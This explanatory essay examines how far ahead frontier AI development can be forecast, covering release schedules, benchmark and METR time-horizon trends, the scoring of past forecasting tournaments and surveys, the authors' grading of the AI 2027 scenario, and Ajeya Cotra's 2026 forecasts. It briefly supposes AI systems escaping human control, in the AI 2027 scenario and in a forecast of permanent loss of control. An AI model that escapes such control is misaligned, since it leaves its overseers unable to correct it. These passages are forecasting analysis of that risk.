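# Forecasting horizons in frontier AI development: what can be predicted twelve weeks and twelve months ahead

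## What does it mean to predict AI development twelve weeks or twelve months ahead?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build most of them. Forecasting frontier AI means predicting, preferably with probabilities, what future ones will be able to do, when companies will release them, and what effects their use will have. Twelve weeks is about a business quarter and twelve months is a budget year, so companies, safety researchers and governments plan over both periods, whether or not they can predict that far ahead.

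People close to the field disagree sharply about how far ahead they can predict. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported both remarks and added that even most people who fear such outcomes expect them in years, not months. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, could not quantify even the current effect of AI on the company's research, saying publicly that AI is speeding it up, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

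### How companies make a frontier model

Research comes first and has no fixed length. Engineers compare ideas by training many smaller models, generate artificial training data, and train some models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about a tenth went to the final training runs of models it released. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. The final runs' share of the calculations performed, rather than of the money spent, is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Frontier companies run these experiments because they do not know which ideas will still work at full scale.

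The main training run comes next, and in it the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Large runs in 2024 took up to about 90 days. The research group Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a company that started later would have better chips and algorithms and would overtake. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. During the run, engineers track the training loss, which is the model's average error in predicting its training text. They can forecast the loss fairly well, but not which tasks the finished model will be able to do.

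Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and engineers reward the successful attempts. Companies rarely publish how long post-training takes, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 provides an indirect clue. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 as the date of the model's most recent knowledge, and Anthropic released it on 24 July, so all the work after the latest training data fitted into eight to twelve weeks. At this stage developers do not know how much ability the extra training will add, or whether it will run without a break. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models over the summer of 2026 and resumed only on 1 October, under strict containment.

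Companies learn what a model can do by testing it, and the results can change the release schedule. A single evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, takes at least one to two weeks. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after it determined that the model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that threshold may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI would probably have planned for those tests from the start had it been sure earlier that the model might reach the threshold.

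Epoch AI notes that developers often release models weeks or months after training ends, and often in phases. Anthropic gave invited users Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, nine weeks before it released Claude Fable 5, its first model of that class for general use. According to the chronology in systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*, a US export-control order suspended access three days after the Fable 5 launch, and Anthropic began restoring it only on 1 July. Engineers could not have predicted that interruption from a training curve.

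### One release or several

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, with six other main models, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6, in between. The gaps between successive releases ranged from 4 to 14 weeks and averaged 8, based on Epoch AI's list of release dates and the date of the Astra launch. According to its *Release notes*, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, exactly twelve weeks after Fable 5.

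The leading model changes at a similar pace. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's combined index of model ability for about a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with models staying on top for a median of about seven weeks. Many of those changes were small. The investor Tunguz counted only large increases in the best score on a different index and found a median gap of about three and a half months between them.

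In twelve weeks, a given company makes one release, perhaps two, and the field takes roughly one large step. In twelve months, the company makes six or seven releases and the field takes three or four large steps. A model that will be released to the public in twelve weeks almost certainly exists already in some form, and people at the company can try it. A model that is twelve months away may depend on experiments that nobody has run, and its developers will build it with the help of models that do not exist yet.

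### Six things one may try to predict

Whether AI progress is predictable depends on what is being forecast. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania roughly separates forecasts of AI's capabilities from forecasts of its effects. He says people who predicted that AI would get much better very fast have been right, while the transformation of the world that others predicted hasn't happened yet. A finer division of forecasts has six parts.

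An aggregate trend averages over many tests and companies, so a chance result on one test or at one company affects it less. The frontier score on Epoch AI's index, for example, has risen in a straight line by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer) appeared. GPT-5 is at 150 on this index, and Claude Fable 5, ten months later, scored about 162.

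Scores on a single benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, are much more erratic. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 80.8% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, while the aggregate index rose by five points. Opus 4.7 then scored 87.6%, but systems-analysis.ru attributes much of that jump to a change in the grading. Benchmarks also saturate, which means that scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer tells the best models apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, so forecasters have little left to predict there.

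A particular discovery either happens by a given date or does not, so a forecast that extends a trend can miss it. Non-reasoning models had gained only about 6 index points a year. Extending that trend in the summer of 2024 was reasonable, but it missed the arrival of reasoning models, which broke the trend.

Release dates depend on ability and on what managers, rivals and officials decide. FutureSearch's median date for a "step change" OpenAI model was 31 March 2028, based partly on competitors' responses and OpenAI's safety checks.

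Revenue and use depend on customers and on whether a model can do work that is messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's data on real tasks inside the company, which show that the length of task AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks implied.

Effects on society, such as lost jobs or faster growth, are the furthest removed from the training run. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates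 are 69 years apart even though the two questions sound nearly alike, so quoting either one as "the" forecast could mislead readers.

Each of these six has its own forecast horizon, which is how far ahead someone can predict it more accurately than with a simple guess such as "the same as last year" or "as often as in the past". A quantity may have a horizon of two years even when an event it causes has a horizon of two weeks.

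### How to state a forecast, and how to score it

A careful forecaster gives a spread of outcomes. The median forecast is the value the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. For a group of forecasters, it is the middle answer. The forecaster sees a one-in-ten chance that the outcome will fall below the 10th percentile, and the same chance that it will fall above the 90th.

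Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses a forecast that Kokotajlo made before his November alarm. Kokotajlo estimated when AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, his 10th percentile was 2027, and his 90th was beyond 2050. Newspapers would print "2030", and most readers would take that to mean "between 2029 and 2031", a much narrower range than his.

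A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely should happen. Good forecasting requires calibration, but calibration is fairly easy to achieve. Suppose three people forecast the same ten yes-or-no questions about the next twelve weeks, and seven of the events happen.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average, across all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

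- Anna says 50% every time. Her score is 0.25, the mark of someone who knows nothing.
- Ben says 70% every time. He is perfectly calibrated and scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.
- Carla says 90% for seven questions, of which six come true, and 20% for the other three, of which one comes true. She scores (6 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.64 + 2 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16.

Ben knew how often such things happen. Carla also knew something about which ones would happen, so she scored better than Ben despite two bad misses. If her advantage disappears when the same kinds of question are about events twelve months ahead, her forecast horizon for those kinds of question is shorter than a year.

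Ten questions are far too few to establish this for a real person, and the shortage of resolved forecasts is worse in AI forecasting. In 2026, nobody can fully score a forecast about 2030. Sarma and colleagues list this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### METR's time horizon is something else

The best-known trend in the field is in METR's "time horizon", which measures a model's ability by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The term is easy to confuse with a forecast horizon, but a model's time horizon of one week does not mean that anyone can predict AI development one week ahead.

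Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person seconds (pick the shell script out of four file names), and one eight-hour task asks for a large speed-up of a tool that tests trading strategies. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran AI models on all of them, and fitted a curve for each model:

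p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half, so p is 50% when t equals h, the time horizon. With β at 1 and natural logarithms, the model succeeds one time in three on a task twice as long as h, and four times in five on a task a quarter as long as h. This fits the finding by Kwa and colleagues that time horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%.

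METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, so the time horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work alone. Nor does it mean that a model can do any job of that length, since the tasks used to measure it are self-contained and a computer can mark them, which is not true of most office work.

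Time-horizon estimates for single models are rough. In January, METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could establish an upper limit. The growth rate is more certain, because a task set that happens to be too easy or too hard shifts the estimates for all models together. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days.

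METR has since added longer tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast progress and growing difficulty in measuring it. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update's main figures are a task length of about a working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

### A strong claim and a weak one

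The claim that AI development is unpredictable can mean that nobody can say anything useful about it a year ahead, or, more weakly, that people can forecast trends a year ahead but mostly not particular events.

Few people argue that nothing about AI development can be predicted, but some come close to saying so about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *Why I'm Skeptical of AGI Timelines (And You Should Be Too)*, from 2025, rejects nearly every published date, though it acknowledges that Kokotajlo foresaw the main trends behind ChatGPT and its successors years earlier. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" summarizes Kokotajlo's probability distribution over dates, and his own, more fairly than any single year does. He also grants that the phrase understates how much information such a distribution contains. For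 example, a 10% chance of AGI within a year is useful information to a government.

The weak form has more supporters. Kwa and colleagues trust their slope more than the figure for any one model. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power, investment and scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate a model's training error to its size, data and computing power) are useful for prediction, but they decline to endorse a date for AGI.

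Naam objects that a benchmark trend can continue on schedule and still mislead about real work, in which case forecasting it is a smaller achievement than it looks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi warns that small changes in acceleration can greatly change when things happen. METR gives an example from the AI Futures Project's model, in which changing one poorly known setting for how the trend bends moves the arrival of the first fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

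Reliably forecasting even one useful quantity a year ahead would refute the strong claim. The weak claim is harder to test, partly because many "events" are only a trend crossing a threshold. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and found that models would reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the time horizon is one working week (40 hours) in late 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach 167 hours around mid-2027, a year before that range begins.

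## How accurate have forecasts made a year or more ahead been?

Most early forecasts underestimated progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition problems with free-form answers, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

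The best model at the time solved 6.9% of MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress. The score in June 2022 was already 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the group's 90% intervals. Some of this overconfidence may come from Hypermind's entry form, which limited how wide a range people could give.

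The MATH forecast missed by so much largely because of one paper. Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, when the best score was still about 7%, the same forecast would have been slightly too optimistic.

Forecasts for June 2023 were more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several groups' forecasts with the actual results, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had entered his own forecasts in July 2022, and the results fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. In his published reasoning, Steinhardt had named most of the sources of improvement in advance, but he forgot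 that newer models would also train on more data. He acknowledges that two questions provide only a limited track record.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate probability forecasts in tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred, including one on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

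| Result that occurred | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One event that forecasters gave a 9% chance is weak evidence against them, since such events should happen about one time in eleven, but four unlikely events together are stronger evidence. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 by the experts'. A better language model raises all four scores, however, so the events are far from independent and the evidence against both groups is much weaker than those odds imply. The experts' forecasts still look clearly better than the superforecasters'.

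Some of the experts' advantage may have come from knowing about recent results rather than from better judgment. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, barely above what Minerva had already scored. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have heard about Minerva in time.

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI but overestimated climate technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they captured 0.01 million. The experts were even more optimistic on both measures.

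Over all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat "no change", and it did not beat the extended trend. This is a poor result for forecasts made two to three years ahead, but it is weaker evidence against AI forecasting than it seems. Predicting no change would have been terrible for MATH, but it works very well for rare events and slow-moving quantities, which many of the questions concerned.

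Even then, forecasters did not always underestimate progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), a study of forecasts that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, cites an earlier review of 64 resolved AI questions. That review found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

### The survey for 2025

The fullest one-year test so far comes from AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. It collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI published the results in a joint analysis with the organizers. Five of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research.

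| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (seven open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 equals a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking-competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
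| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts. On every row, the median was closer to the result than a forecast of no change would have been, usually by a wide margin. The margin was narrow on SWE-bench Verified, where the median missed by 7 points and a forecast of no change from o3's 71.7% would have missed by 9.

Beating an extended trend is a harder test, and it's not obvious what the trend was. On OSWorld, the best score was about 12% in April 2024 and 24.5% eight months later, and those two data points fit more than one curve. Extending them in a straight line gives about 43% for the end of 2025, well below the median forecast and further from the truth. Assuming that the score would keep doubling every eight months gives 69%, which is closer to the truth than the median forecast.

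Epoch AI judged the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when the recorded result was 66.3%, but it later corrected the result to 72.6%, nearly 13 points from the forecast. The benchmark's maintainers had also replaced or changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so respondents had forecast scores on a somewhat different test from the one used to resolve the question.

Forecasts for Cybench were too low, partly because AI Digest gave respondents the wrong starting score. It told them the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, and adding that to 45% gives 72%, which would have halved the error. Some respondents also expected companies to hold back high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Several respondents argued that companies were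 tuning their models to that benchmark and that scores usually climb fast until a test is nearly saturated. Epoch AI still finds these arguments sound and is unsure why scores stopped near 81%.

### What o3 did to the FrontierMath forecast

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024. About a week later, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, and reported that it scored about 24% on FrontierMath, a benchmark less than two months old on which the previous best score was about 2%. Cotra later reviewed her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had been too optimistic on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

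The survey was open before and after the o3 announcement, so it shows how one surprise affected a year-ahead forecast. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the final leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it. By the end of 2024, the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was already too low. In Epoch AI's analysis, that median was about 30 points below the actual result, while the later group's was about 10 points above it.

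The combined median of 40% missed by less than a point, but it combines one group of forecasts that was far too low with another that was moderately too high. It was accurate partly because of when AI Digest happened to open and close the survey. If the survey had closed in mid-December, the FrontierMath forecast would have been the worst in the table.

The later group's error is understandable. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, and the highest score Epoch AI found when it ran o3 on the benchmark was 18.7%. Forecasts were judged against Epoch AI's measurements, so people who reasoned from 24% started too high. An Epoch AI analyst made a similar mistake in May 2025, expecting a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and now attributes it to reading too much into o3.

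### Risk levels and public concern

AI Digest also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' dangerous abilities, on a scale that then ran from low to critical. The median respondent gave 60% to a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, and 65% to the same rise in model autonomy, meaning the ability to act without human control. OpenAI had reported both rises by April 2025, so these two questions tested forecasts only about three months ahead rather than twelve.

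The median forecast gave a 30% chance that OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. Many respondents doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people without expertise. Epoch AI counts the rise as having happened, because GPT-5.2 seems to meet that bar. But after OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025, Binksmith and colleagues planned in May to mark the question as ambiguous. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could settle that question.

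That one ruling changes how accurate the group looks. With the weapons question included, the median's Brier score is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Without it, the score is 0.14, and the forecasts look well informed. Three questions are too few to draw much of a conclusion from either score.

Respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. The polling firm Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, and in 2024 about 0.4% named computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. A few respondents forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety fears to get wide public attention.

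### Revenue

Respondents gave a median forecast of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, which surprised Epoch AI's analyst more than any other result.

An outdated starting figure explains part of the error. AI Digest gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI now estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, and applying that to Epoch's figure gives about $22 billion, which removes about two-fifths of the error. The rest came from growth that respondents did not expect, as many wrote that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it rose about 4.8-fold.

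Some forecasters may have confused annualized revenue with total revenue for the year, which is lower when sales are rising. Cotra, who had forecast about $17 billion, first thought she had made this mistake, but then realized that she had probably multiplied the baseline by a growth factor. Of the 33 written explanations that Epoch AI could read, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly referred to the full year's total, and 22 were too vague to tell.

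The survey's background notes contained enough information for a better forecast. OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024. Sixteen more months of growth at that rate would bring it to about $18 billion, already more than the median forecast for all three companies combined. Anthropic's had grown roughly tenfold in fifteen months, to a projected $1 billion, and another year at that rate would bring it to about $6 billion. The two companies' total would then be a little over $24 billion. This calculation is easy to choose in hindsight, and two data points per company are thin evidence of a trend. Still, a skilled forecast should be more accurate than a simple extrapolation like this, and the median of 317 people was not. Respondents may have been held back by OpenAI's own projection, also in the notes, of $11.6 billion in revenue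 for the whole of 2025.

Three forecasters on Metaculus answered the same question in early 2025 and arrived at $19.7 billion, which was also much too low. A forecast from so few people is weak evidence that the error extended beyond AI Digest's readers.

Other forecasts have been too high. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and sketched AI revenue of roughly $100 billion a year on the way there. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is one person's grading, done with a lot of help from an AI model, but even the highest revenue estimate it cites for March 2026, about $60 billion, is well below that sketch. Investment in data centres, however, exceeded Aschenbrenner's projection.

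### AI 2027 graded by its authors

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than people. They included many numbers so that they could check the scenario later, and did so in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each number into a pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast as the scenario. Overall, it estimates that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

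That figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58% to 66%. Weighting all fifteen predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them are about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors preferred the lower figures because most of their uncertainty is about how capable a model will be with a given amount of computing power, and capability can be tracked directly.

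The individual predictions varied in accuracy. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than the scenario predicted for leading companies. The top American companies were within two months of each other, whereas the scenario had one company leading its rivals by three to nine months.

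METR's time horizon at 80% success rose at 104% of the pace predicted by a typical path from the scenario's forecasting model, but at 66% of the pace shown in the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error.

The speed-up that AI gives to research on AI software is central to the scenario, but the forecast of it scored badly. The main reason was again the baseline, which the specialists who made the forecast had set too high. METR later published a trial in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed open-source programmers down. The AI Futures Project explained that its estimate of the speed-up for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The speed-up had grown during the year, but from a lower start.

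The grade had risen by August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. A higher figure was reasonable because the February grading had stopped at the end of 2025, and coding models improved quickly after that. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that agentic coding, where a model programs by itself, had progressed faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. AI companies' revenue had also moved further ahead of the scenario, and by spring their valuations had roughly caught up with it.

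The August grading also used a different list of predictions. It left out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been slow, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. It also graded the research speed-up separately for public models and for models inside the companies. Dropping a prediction that was behind schedule raises the average even without faster progress, while dropping predictions that were mostly on schedule may lower it. The rise from 65% to 70–90% therefore reflects both faster progress and the changed list, and the published figures don't allow the two effects to be separated cleanly. The scenario's biggest error in the August grading was overestimating public concern, as the survey respondents had also done. The consolidation of China's AI companies under the state, which the scenario placed in mid-2026,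 had not visibly happened.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were surprised in the other direction. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* calculates that, if this is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which it calls "very unexpected".

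### Is the pattern real?

Epoch AI judged the 2025 survey's forecasts mostly right on benchmarks and mixed on everything else. This suggests that forecasters had better data to extrapolate for benchmarks than for real-world effects. That is plausible, but the contrast in accuracy is weaker than it looks.

Percentage scores have a ceiling, which makes errors look small. The median forecast for Cybench implied that the best model would fail 38% of the tasks, but it failed 18%, so the forecast was off by a factor of about two, much as it was for revenue. *AI 2027* showed the opposite pattern, forecasting OpenAI's revenue well and SWE-bench Verified scores poorly. Its revenue forecast had an advantage, though, because it was written in April 2025, with more recent figures and only about eight months to cover.

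The ranges people gave are better evidence that revenue was hard to forecast. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, meaning a range that should contain the result four times in five. For each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the result, compared with 58% for revenue. The average across those six questions and the one on public concern was about 77%, so the respondents as a group were only slightly overconfident. However, only about a third of them gave intervals, and they were probably the more careful third.

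### Did anyone see it coming?

AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mostly through its newsletter and social media, so they don't represent AI experts, let alone the public. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. People with these views had good reason to forecast high benchmark scores. High forecasts did well in 2025, but the same respondents might have been badly wrong in a year of slower progress.

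Within the survey, though, people's expectations about the distant future had little relation to their accuracy. Those who expected such machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were only slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, and chance could easily explain the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar in its 2022 tournament, where accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks of the coming century. Accuracy about next year's benchmarks is therefore only a weak reason to trust someone's forecasts for 2040.

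An accurate median also doesn't show that any particular person could foresee the result. If half of a group predicts 10% and the other half predicts 70%, the median can be about right even though everyone is wrong. The forecasts for FrontierMath came close to this. In a group of several hundred, some people will be close to the right answer on any given question. Foresight would mean that the same people are close repeatedly and that others could identify them beforehand.

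The leaderboard partly supports that. Staff of the AI Futures Project, who think about these questions for a living, took 10th, 16th and 41st place out of 413, much better than chance. But Jonas Vollmer, who came 10th, made his weakest forecast relative to other respondents on SWE-bench Verified, and Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo made theirs on RE-Bench. All three had expected more progress than there was. Cotra came third overall, but her revenue forecast was only about $1 billion closer than the median forecast.

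## What did forecasters expect of 2026, and what happened?

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the survey for 2025, published her forecasts for the year on Planned Obsolescence. She gave numbers for nearly all of them and has since checked them twice, so they are unusually easy to follow.

Cotra expected that the longest time horizon METR reported by 31 December would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40 hours. Another year of growth at the long-run rate would have taken the record from Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes to just under 20 hours. She added a few hours because growth seemed to have sped up recently.

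Cotra revised that forecast after about seven weeks. METR had estimated a time horizon of roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Counted in doublings, this was more than half the growth she had expected for the whole year. In early March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. Because the 12-hour figure was very uncertain, she relied more on the 19 software tasks in METR's set that take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She thought that after ten more months of progress, models were unlikely to still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks, and her new guess was over 100 hours.

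In its November update, METR put the figure at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is well above Cotra's January median, at her 80th percentile, and far below her March guess. Growth at METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months would add only about a third by the end of December. So her January range was roughly right, and her March guess was probably too high, as were the FrontierMath forecasts of people who answered the 2025 survey after o3. The comparison is rough because METR now uses newer, longer tasks.

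Other forecasters had the same trouble with the time horizon at 80% success. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among AI experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from a record of 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Invited users already had that model when the survey opened, so the experts making eight-month forecasts lacked only its measurement.

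Cotra's forecast for Epoch AI's combined index has done better. She expected it to rise from 154 to 169 over the year, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June, close to what a steady rise would give. She forecast $110 billion in annualized revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion, but the result depends on December's sales. She also gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year AI could do nearly all the research at the leading company, and a 0.5% chance that people would permanently lose control of some AI systems.

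### Ten tasks

In January, Cotra also listed ten concrete tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. She scored them as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Task | Probability | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon, or a similar game, as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
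| Play *Slay the Spire 2*, a strategy card game, like a top player with 50 hours' practice | 20% | Not done |
| Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Organize a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from done |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph of instructions | 80% | Not done, but close |
| Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not done |
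| Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones that sell | 80% | Probably done |
| Make a long text game that matches or beats one of her favourites | 20% | Not done |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal | 20% | Ambiguous |

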